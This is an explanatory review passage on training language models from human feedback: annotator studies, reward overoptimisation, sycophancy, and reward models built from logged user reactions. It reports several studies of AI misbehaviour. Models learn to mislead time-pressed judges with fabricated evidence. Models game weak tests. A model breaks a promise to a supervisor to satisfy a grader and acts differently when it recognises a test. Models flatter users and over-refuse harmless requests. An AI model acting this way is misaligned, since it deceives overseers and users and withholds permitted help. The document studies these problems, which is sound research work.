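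## Experiments with paid annotators

Experiments with paid annotators can isolate the effect of training, at least for the prompts and instructions that the researchers chose, but they can't show whether somebody who relied on the model for six months would be better off.

Many of the best-known experiments used models from 2020 to 2024 that are now obsolete, but later work has tested several of the patterns they found.

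### Better summaries and better answers

Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Longer summaries can cover more, so to limit the effect of length they used only posts whose authors had written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. The preference-trained models still learned to write longer summaries. After adjusting for length, the researchers estimated that annotators would prefer their larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, roughly 5 percentage points less than before the adjustment. Annotators also gave that model's summaries the highest score for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for a model of the same size that had only imitated human summaries.

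The comparison shows that preference training added to what the model gained from imitation, but not that collecting preferences was the best use of the budget. Annotators spent thousands of hours on the training data, and the team could not afford to test how well the model would have done if the annotators had spent that time writing good summaries for it to imitate.

Ouyang and colleagues found that annotators preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, annotators preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. People had written many of the test prompts for InstructGPT, so the researchers repeated the test on prompts sent to GPT-3 and got similar results.

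The small model won more because GPT-3 followed instructions badly than because the small model knew a lot. On a test of truthfulness, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size, although the larger versions did better. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT models invented information 21% of the time and GPT-3 models 41%.

Other improvements depended on the instructions. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but the advantage disappeared without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, because training had made it better at following instructions. It also tended to treat false premises as true. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it produced several theories, along with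 a statement that there was no hard scientific evidence for them.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks. Annotators preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Those collections consist largely of tasks that a program can mark easily, such as classification and question answering, but such tasks made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. InstructGPT's advantage therefore came partly from training on the kinds of request customers make, which a company can learn from its users without asking them to rate anything.

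### What agreement between annotators means

Two people who choose at random between two answers agree half the time, so agreement rates need reading against 50%, not zero.

| Study | Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | Annotators with researchers | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | Researchers with one another | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, instructions | Annotators who supplied training data, with one another | 73% |
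| Ouyang and colleagues, instructions | Annotators who supplied none, with one another | 77% |
| Bai and colleagues, open conversation | Crowdworkers with researchers | 63% |

Suppose every comparison had one correct choice and two judges made mistakes independently and equally often. If each was right 84% of the time, they would agree 73% of the time. If each was right 75% of the time, they would agree 63% of the time. Real judges also disagree because their tastes differ, and the agreement rate doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from mistakes.

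Management probably explains some of the gap between the studies. OpenAI's researchers supervised their annotators closely. Bai and colleagues selected crowdworkers mainly by spot-checking how well they wrote, and never filtered them by agreement. But the tasks differed too. Annotators can check a short summary against its source text, while an open-ended conversation may have several good replies.

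High agreement can also come from teaching everyone the same standard, including its flaws. If the instructions tell annotators to reward humility, they may all prefer a hedging answer to the question of what happens when a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned InstructGPT with the preferences of their annotators, who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and with their own preferences, since they wrote the instructions. They do not claim to have captured human values in general. To save money, they had only one annotator judge most comparisons, so the data seldom show which prompts people would disagree about.

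Annotators who supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who did, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of a few people. This check was limited, though, because both groups came from the same vendors and did the same job.

### How far training can push a reward model

Stiennon and colleagues also observed overoptimisation with real annotators. They trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked annotators to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the reward model predicted further improvement, but annotators liked the summaries less and less. Eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with annotators' preferences.

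Measuring that curve precisely would take a huge number of human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead replaced the annotators with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. Then they optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's scores for their answers.

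The results fit two simple curves. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. The gain in gold score is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty. The first constant sets how quickly quality rises at the start. The second sets how strongly errors in the reward model drag it down as the policy moves away from familiar answers.

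The best place to stop is where the slope of each curve is zero. For best-of-$n$ selection, this is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is lost. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, quality would peak at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then used it to correctly predict results for up to 60,000.

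Bigger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so policies could train against them for longer before quality fell. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times did not help. A larger policy started from a higher score and had less to gain, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one.

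The KL penalty was less of a safeguard in these experiments than its role in the theory suggests. Much like stopping early, it made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, but it did not raise the quality at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. Bai and colleagues used a penalty so small that they thought it might be unnecessary.

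Direct preference methods also overoptimise, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the curve used for reinforcement learning to these methods, measuring quality by GPT-4's choices. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

More recent work connects the best stopping point to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the gain from $M$ comparisons when the policy may move at most a KL divergence of $K$ from its start. Leaving out a term for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, the gain grows roughly as

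$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The developer should therefore let $K$ grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller $K$ wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 11%. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97–99% of the variation in the results.

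Both sets of experiments measure how well a policy satisfies a gold model, so they miss any difference between what annotators choose and what they would want on reflection. They also treat quality as a single number. Bai and colleagues encountered a more complicated version of the problem when they trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together. Some of their early models recommended therapy whenever a person expressed any displeasure. The researchers attribute this to harmlessness being easier to learn than helpfulness, since a refusal or a referral easily earns a high harmlessness score. Their instructions made this worse because crowdworkers testing for harm had to pick the *more* harmful of two replies, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid but few thoughtful replies to worrying requests.

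### Fresh comparisons against a fixed set

Repeated rounds of fresh comparisons and training should reduce overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that distances add up. Splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds then gives

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

This is $k$ times the gain from one round of length $d/k$, so four rounds, each stopped at its peak, would produce four times the gain of one. The formula must fail for large $k$, since splitting training into ever shorter rounds can't improve a model without limit.

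In the toy model of flattery, four rounds of fresh ratings made the policy worse because the raters were biased. A gold model doesn't have this problem, since its ratings are correct by definition. New comparisons can correct a reward model's mistakes about what its raters prefer, but they can't remove the raters' bias.

Bai and colleagues tried the approach with people, updating their models weekly and collecting 22,000 new comparisons over roughly five weeks. To rule out the effect of having more data, they trained two models on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first model's data compared answers from the starting model, while the second's was divided equally among the starting model's answers, the best of several samples, and the weekly models' answers. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model.

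The experiment shows that comparisons between better answers are more useful than the same number of comparisons between worse ones. It doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly refresh, which supplied only a third of the second dataset.

This experiment came closest of the early ones to a deployment loop, because the people giving feedback set the tasks themselves and continued the conversation from the reply they chose. But the team trained a new model each time instead of updating the old one. The group was also small, and about 20 crowdworkers produced 80% of the data. A public service would have far more people giving feedback, and they would have less reason to try hard.

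The weekly models also made the annotators' job harder, because the differences between answers become more difficult to judge as the answers improve. The final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices correctly 74% of the time for the starting model's answers, but only 67% for the weekly models' answers.

In 2026, a team at Google DeepMind shortened the cycle from a week to 64 comparisons. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared four schedules on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model:

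- **Offline:** collect every comparison on the starting model's answers, then train.
- **Periodic:** train again from the start after every 25,600 comparisons, using answers from the latest policy.
- **Online:** adjust the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64.
- **Online with exploration:** also estimate how uncertain the reward model is, and use that to decide which answers to compare.

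The last schedule needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline training on 200,000. The saving comes from all parts of the method combined, not from fresh answers alone. The result improves on the slow growth that Aouad and colleagues describe but doesn't contradict it, because their formula assumes that the pairs are fixed in advance without knowledge of which answers are good, whereas an online method uses earlier comparisons to choose the next ones.

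With rapid updating, earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, which preserved more of the gains than slowing training or returning to an earlier checkpoint.

No annotators took part. Instead, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices simulated the annotators' choices and also judged the final policies. A policy that learned to exploit a flaw in the reward model would therefore have looked successful. The paper's larger claim, that a million comparisons could be as effective as a billion, is an extrapolation. For weaker models, fresh data may not be the best starting point, as Sun, Li and colleagues found with Zephyr.

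### Do annotators reward agreement?

If annotators favour answers that agree with the user, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will favour those answers too. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these labels. It was right 71% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

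Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. The strongest feature changed an answer's chance of winning by only about 6 percentage points, but training can magnify an effect of that size. Under the formula for the best policy, a 56% preference at a KL-penalty strength of 0.1 multiplies the odds of giving the preferred answer by about 11.

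The researchers also tested 266 common misconceptions. For each, they prepared a persuasive, sycophantic answer that agreed with the user and two truthful ones, a bare correction and a correction with an explanation. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the sycophantic answers, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts with the help of another reward model. The sycophantic answer usually lost to a correction with an explanation, but it won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

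Similarly, crowdworkers tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up. Sharma and colleagues expected them to be more reliable because they were not the people who held the mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues' conjecture also implies that users judging answers to their own questions would do worse, though the experiment doesn't measure how much worse.

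Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, the language model became more likely to praise a text when the user claimed to like it and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when the same reward model was used to choose the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated such mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so annotators' preferences can't be the only cause.

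In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models. Base models rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, but every checkpoint with further training did so to some degree. When the objection named a different answer, most of these models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The habit therefore develops after pretraining, but it can't be attributed to preference training specifically, because the later stages also include imitating example conversations.

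*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found that they do not study how people perceive it. When a model gives way to a user's objection, the user may see it as spineless, polite or persuaded, and would rate it differently in each case.

### When annotators run out of time

Annotators can also prefer a wrong answer because they don't notice that it is wrong. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", yet the crowdworkers often preferred replies with broken web links, which they could have detected with a single click.

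*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes such errors harder to catch. The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters on each task. They then recruited 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from before or after the reinforcement learning.

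The reading task used two reward models. One was trained on visitors' general preferences on Chatbot Arena, and the other on people's judgments of arguments on the same kind of task.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in answers judged correct | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate before training | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
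| Judges' error rate after training | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |

The share of answers that were actually correct barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than chance after training. They accepted 65% of that model's wrong answers, up from 41% before training. The trained models quoted evidence selectively or made it up, and gave consistent arguments for false conclusions. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

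In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues trained the model by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests available, rather than programs that annotators chose. They had noticed that their judges mostly ran a couple of simple tests, and this reward matched the judges' verdicts almost as well as the judges matched one another. The experiment shows that optimising for a hurried check can produce work that passes the check but fails the task. Stronger tests would have removed much of the incentive to produce such work, and coding systems that train on full test suites already use them.

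The models were small and the time limits tight, so the effect may differ in size on other systems. The researchers also deliberately made the tasks difficult for the judges. Some paid annotators face similar difficulty, as do many ordinary users, who may spend far less than three minutes checking an answer.

### Learning what the grader wants

All these habits come from particular weaknesses in the people judging, whereas a reward-seeking model could adapt to any grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* tested o3 for this by fine-tuning one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles, in which the grader rewarded one behaviour and the developer or users wanted the opposite. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy then favours the behaviour that the grader rewards in its documents, its belief about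 the grader must be influencing it.

Setting the grader against users matters because a model that learns only that the grader likes a certain coding style could adopt it on the reasonable assumption that users like it too. As a check, the researchers trained models to please a known party, and the method correctly identified which one.

One test made OpenAI's o3 choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when they said that it rewarded honesty. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. On coding tasks, the model's preferences between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little during training, so it had not just become more suggestible.

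The grader in these documents was an automated program, and the run included no safety training, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about models trained on annotators' choices. But it raises a problem for using annotators as an independent check on a finished model, because a model that recognises a test can give the testers what they want. In one transcript the researchers selected, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and users as a test and submitted code in the style the users preferred.

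## Studies of logged conversations with real users

Logs of real conversations record what people asked a chatbot for, what it answered and what they typed next. Researchers don't set the tasks or pay for the judgments, as they do in experiments with annotators. They have used such logs to study how often the user's next message contains feedback, and whether training on those messages improves a model.

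### The public logs

Most companies keep their logs private, so much of the published work draws on two public collections. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to record their conversations anonymously. It has just over a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, mainly with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). The other, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), has a million conversations from a demonstration of the open model Vicuna and from Chatbot Arena. These conversations were with 25 models and came from up to 210,000 internet addresses, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026).

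WildChat's users mostly wanted help with their own tasks, while LMSYS users were often trying the models out. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions, with hostile and explicit prompts concentrated near the start.

Neither group is a fair sample of the people who use chatbots now, and some of the traffic did not come from people chatting. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, removed requests that began by telling ChatGPT to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They also dropped anyone with more than 100 conversations, because a program had often written the messages. WildChat later grew to 4.8 million conversations, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) leaves out everything from September 2024 onwards because of huge spikes in daily traffic. WildChat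 identifies users only by a scrambled internet address, so it may count an office full of people as one user or one person as several.

### What people write next

To find out how often people give feedback without being asked, one of the researchers behind *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) read the first 300 LMSYS conversations in which the user wrote more than once. After the team set aside those that were offensive or not in English, 223 remained. Of these, 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in all:

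| What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for something the answer left out | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and how to fix it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Points out an error only | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praises or thanks the model | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Criticism outnumbers praise by ten to one. According to the researchers, this is because a correction may get the user a better answer, while thanks are of little practical use. Jin and colleagues add that satisfied users often just leave. Only about a third of LMSYS conversations have a second user message, so most contain no written reaction.

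People don't always agree on what counts as feedback. When a second annotator labelled 68 of the conversations, agreement on whether feedback was present was 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Software did worse when Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Mixtral, an open language model, to find the same 101 cases. It returned 134 passages, of which 58 were right. When they removed the five categories from its instructions and asked only for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, it returned 693 passages and none matched. Some were the user's original request, written before there was an answer to react to.

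The team then ran the version with categories on the whole collection and got about 174,000 pieces of feedback. If it was as accurate as in the test, more than half of these would be mistakes, though the researchers considered many of the mistakes debatable.

### Why the counts disagree

Published estimates of how often users give feedback vary widely. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in about a hundred conversations and found feedback in more than half of the messages at each of those turns. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat as neutral (82%), negative (17%) or positive (1%). A count by Jin and colleagues falls between these two.

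| Study | Follow-ups | Who labelled them | Share with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, WildChat | 179 messages from 34 conversations | The researchers | 92% |
| Liu and colleagues, LMSYS | 148 messages from 74 conversations | The researchers | 72% |
| Jin and colleagues, WildChat | Multi-turn conversations | GPT-4o | 38% |
| Peng and colleagues, WildChat | 10,000 messages | gpt-oss-120b | 18% |

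Part of the gap comes from how the studies define feedback. Liu and colleagues give "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as an example of implicit feedback, because the first answer evidently left something out. Peng and colleagues told their labelling model to treat a follow-up question as neutral unless it showed clear approval or annoyance. Jin and colleagues count a new attempt at the same task as feedback if the user revises the request or adds to it, but not if the user only repeats it. In one of their examples, a user building a fictional world asks what wearing a hood means there, then asks how different social classes see it. They label the second question as feedback, though it could just as easily be curiosity.

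Different definitions of feedback can't explain the whole gap. Peng and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that about 14% of the neutral messages were related follow-up questions, while the rest were new requests. Counting all the follow-up questions as feedback would raise their total from 18% to only about 29%.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from sampling. For LMSYS, Liu and colleagues reused conversations that the 2024 study had selected because they contained feedback. They chose the WildChat conversations at random, but there were only 34, and almost half of the follow-ups came from the fifth turn or later. In Jin and colleagues' count, new attempts with feedback make up 27% of all user messages but 83% of those after the fifth turn. People who get what they want early have less reason to keep writing about it.

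Peng and colleagues' filters may bias their estimate in the other direction. They dropped conversations with more than 20 turns of history and user queries of fewer than five words. If the five-word minimum applied to follow-ups as well as requests, it removed feedback such as "Thank you" and "That's wrong" before the count.

The lower figure is more useful for a developer who needs clear judgments of answers. The higher figures better indicate how often people keep working on the same task, which is useful for a training method that can learn from the wording of a request.

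### What people praise

Users' praise is a poor guide to the quality of an answer. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find answers that users had praised, then measured the toxicity of the prompts behind them with a standard scoring tool. In both collections, these prompts were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. On reading examples, the researchers found users praising the model for going along with improper requests. In LMSYS, many of the prompts whose answers drew praise came from people who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and used encouragement to keep it going.

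The difference in toxicity is small and the detector is weak. When Liu and colleagues tested it on their fully labelled conversations, only about a quarter of the messages it marked as praise were praise. Random mistakes would tend to hide a difference rather than create one, but these mistakes may not be random. The prompts that led to praise were slightly clearer and more demanding than average in WildChat, but much worse than average in LMSYS.

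Most complaints were not about refusals. Fewer than 3% of answers in any group were refusals, and refusals were about as common before complaints as before praise. But even a small number of complaints about refusals can have a large effect on training.

### Rewarding the reaction

A direct way to use the logs is to train on answers that people liked. Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a base model, on about 8,400 answers that had drawn praise. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the fine-tuned model beat the original 78% of the time. Training on the same number of random LMSYS answers gave a win rate of 75%. Adding complaints to the praised answers, with KTO, raised the win rate from 78% to only 79%. Almost all of the improvement came from training a base model on chat answers of any kind, just as most of eBay's gain came from training on logged translations without the reward.

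Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, compared several feedback signals using 3.1 million replies that Meta's BlenderBot gave to the public in 2022 and early 2023. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict the user's reaction, such as whether the user would reply. At each turn, the chatbot wrote 20 candidate replies and sent the one with the best predicted reaction. This is a form of best-of-$N$ selection, and it left the chatbot's weights unchanged.

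| Signal | Lead over the original in crowdworkers' votes | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | | 17% | 9% |
| The user replies | −1 point | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user replies with 20 words or more | +12 points | 17% | 12.5% |
| The user replies joyfully, with 5 words or more | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6% |

Selecting for any reply made the chatbot more provocative but no better liked. Pang and colleagues suggest that it may have antagonised people into answering. The percentages come in half-point steps, which suggests that each is based on 200 replies. If so, the rise from 17% to 24.5% could be chance, but the fall to 8.5% probably isn't. Selecting for joy may also have a drawback, because a chatbot that avoids anything upsetting may avoid serious subjects.

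The experiment is a small example of what theory predicts about training on an imperfect score. Two signals from the same conversations were both plausible signs of a good reply, but one raised the rate of controversial replies and the other lowered it. The crowdworkers' votes did not reveal the unfriendliness either, since their favourite signal was one of the two that increased it.

### A reward model built from 186,000 reactions

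Peng and colleagues wanted a reward model that could score any answer, even ones no user had seen. They heavily filtered the 4.8-million-conversation version of WildChat and had gpt-oss-120b sort users' follow-ups into five levels: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement and clear satisfaction. They discarded the neutral cases and kept 186,000 examples, each labeled from 1 to 4.

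A log rarely contains two answers to the same prompt, so they could not use Bradley-Terry. They used ordinal regression, which breaks the four levels into three yes-or-no questions. Is the level above 1? Above 2? Above 3? If $\ell$ is the true level and $P(\ell > k)$ is the model's estimate for each question, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(\ell > k)\log P(\ell > k) + \mathbb{1}(\ell \le k)\log\big(1 - P(\ell > k)\big)\Big]$$

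where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

$$R = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(\ell > k)$$

If the three estimates for an answer are 0.95, 0.5 and 0.1, its reward is 2.55. The training loss doesn't depend on the levels being equally spaced, but each step is worth one point in the final score.

The resulting model, WildReward, comes in versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model picks the factually correct answer regardless of style, the larger version scored 69.7%, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, a more general test, the larger version scored 86.0% and the best conventional model scored 95.1%. WildReward started from Qwen3, which is newer than the base models of the other eight, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on users'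 reactions.

Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to train a model. During training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote eight answers to each prompt, WildReward picked the best and worst, and the model was trained on these pairs with DPO. Its average score across six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 using ArmoRM, a conventional reward model. When they generated all the answers before training, WildReward raised the score only to 58.6, further evidence that on-policy data helps.

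Some of WildReward's 186,000 labels were inferred from nearby exchanges or based on a model's judgement, rather than on the user's direct reaction to the answer. In the sample of 10,000 follow-ups, negative ones outnumbered positive ones by 17 to 1. In the finished dataset the ratio is closer to 2.4 to 1, judging by the reported size of one batch of added positives. These were 12,310 neutral cases that the team relabelled as positive because the user had reacted well to a similar exchange within two turns. The team checked 20 of them and agreed with the new label in 90%. The labelling instructions also let gpt-oss-120b judge the answer when the user's message was unclear, and label the case positive if the answer was good.

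For the same amount of data, a dataset with ten times as many distinct users produced a better reward model at every size tested. Peng and colleagues avoid counting silence as dislike by discarding neutral messages, but they don't correct for response bias.

### What 572 labels changed

When ChatGPT refused a dangerous request, the user often complained, and the pipeline recorded the refusal as a bad answer. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b review the negative cases for correct refusals, and it found about 572. They relabelled these, about 0.3% of the dataset, and retrained the reward model.

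RM-Bench tests refusals in two ways. In one set of questions the request is dangerous and the reward model should score a refusal above a compliant answer. In the other the request is harmless and it should score the helpful answer above a refusal. A reward model that guessed would get 50% on either. The results for WildReward-4B were:

| Test | Before relabelling | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
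| Dangerous requests: prefers the refusal | 28.5% | 90.4% |
| Harmless requests: prefers the helpful answer | 97.0% | 72.0% |
| Chat | 80.0% | 79.3% |
| Maths | 74.6% | 75.6% |
| Code | 64.8% | 65.8% |

Before the change, the reward model scored the compliant answer higher for more than 70% of dangerous requests. Because of the users' feedback, a developer who used this model to train a chatbot would have been teaching the chatbot to comply with such requests.

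So few labels could have this effect because refusals in WildChat are rare, at under 1% of the answers that Liu and colleagues sampled, and similarly worded. A few hundred complaints may provide most of what a reward model learns about them. If nearly every "I can't help with that" in the data has a bad label, the easiest pattern for the model to learn is that refusing is bad. Relabelling some of those refusals as good breaks that pattern, but it doesn't necessarily teach the model which requests should be refused.

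The scores on harmless requests suggest that it learned this only in part, since it wrongly preferred a refusal 28% of the time, up from 3%. The average of the two refusal scores still rose from 63% to 81%, and most developers would accept that trade-off. Even so, a chatbot trained on the corrected scores might start refusing ordinary questions.

Scores for chat, maths and code each moved by a point or less, so a developer who tested only those abilities would have missed the problem. A developer who read a random sample of the labels would probably have missed it too, because a sample of 100 would contain a mislabelled refusal less than a third of the time. Peng and colleagues checked 100 examples of their finished data and saw little noise. Developers have to search by topic to find errors of this kind.

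The relabelling also overruled users. It used gpt-oss-120b to classify requests as dangerous, so the reward model's scores for refusals largely reflect the values of gpt-oss-120b and its developer rather than users' feedback. This may be the right choice. Meta's team found the same bias in its model of heart reactions, where filtering barely helped. Relabelling may have worked better than filtering because it adds examples of good refusals instead of only removing bad labels.

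### Learning from the words of a follow-up

WildReward reduces a reply such as "I asked for Python, not C++" to a score from 1 to 4. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole message instead. Its method relies on language models' existing ability to give a better answer after reading the complaint.

Let $x$ be the conversation up to the answer, $y$ the answer and $o$ the user's next message. The researchers run the model on the logged answer twice, once with the ordinary prompt and once with a note that contains the user's future message and tells the model to use it as a guide. For each token $y_t$ they compare the two probabilities:

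$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, o, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})}$$

This number is the token's advantage in a policy gradient. When the user's follow-up makes a token more likely, training raises the token's probability without the follow-up too, and when the follow-up makes it less likely, training lowers that probability. The method is called self-distillation because the model with the follow-up in its context is the teacher for the same model without it.

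In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Only the text after "YES" was wrong. If the model originally gave the comma a probability of 0.6 and the complaint reduces this to 0.05, the comma's advantage is $\log(0.05/0.6)$, or about −2.5. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.7 to 0.9, its advantage is about +0.25. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including "YES".

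The method can also cope with follow-ups that are not feedback, so nobody has to sort the messages first. If a user asks for an email and then asks for 27 times 4, the second request has no bearing on how to write the email. The two sets of probabilities are therefore almost the same, the advantages are close to zero, and the model hardly changes.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback. The two Qwen models changed as follows:

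| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard, maths and coding | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 |

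Only the smaller model got clearly worse, and only in maths and coding. Two versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, improved slightly or stayed level on everything. The researchers conclude that the method works best with a model that can reliably use a follow-up.

To check whether the improvement came from copying ChatGPT, they trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so copying did not explain the improvement. ChatGPT's 2023 answers were often worse than what Qwen could already write. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 unfiltered WildChat conversations. Its AlpacaEval score rose by 1.4 points instead of 2.6, and its maths and coding performance fell by 0.6. Conversations with more feedback gave better results, which is some evidence that the users' messages caused the improvement. Shuffling the follow-ups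 between conversations, as the eBay researchers shuffled their star ratings, would test this more directly.

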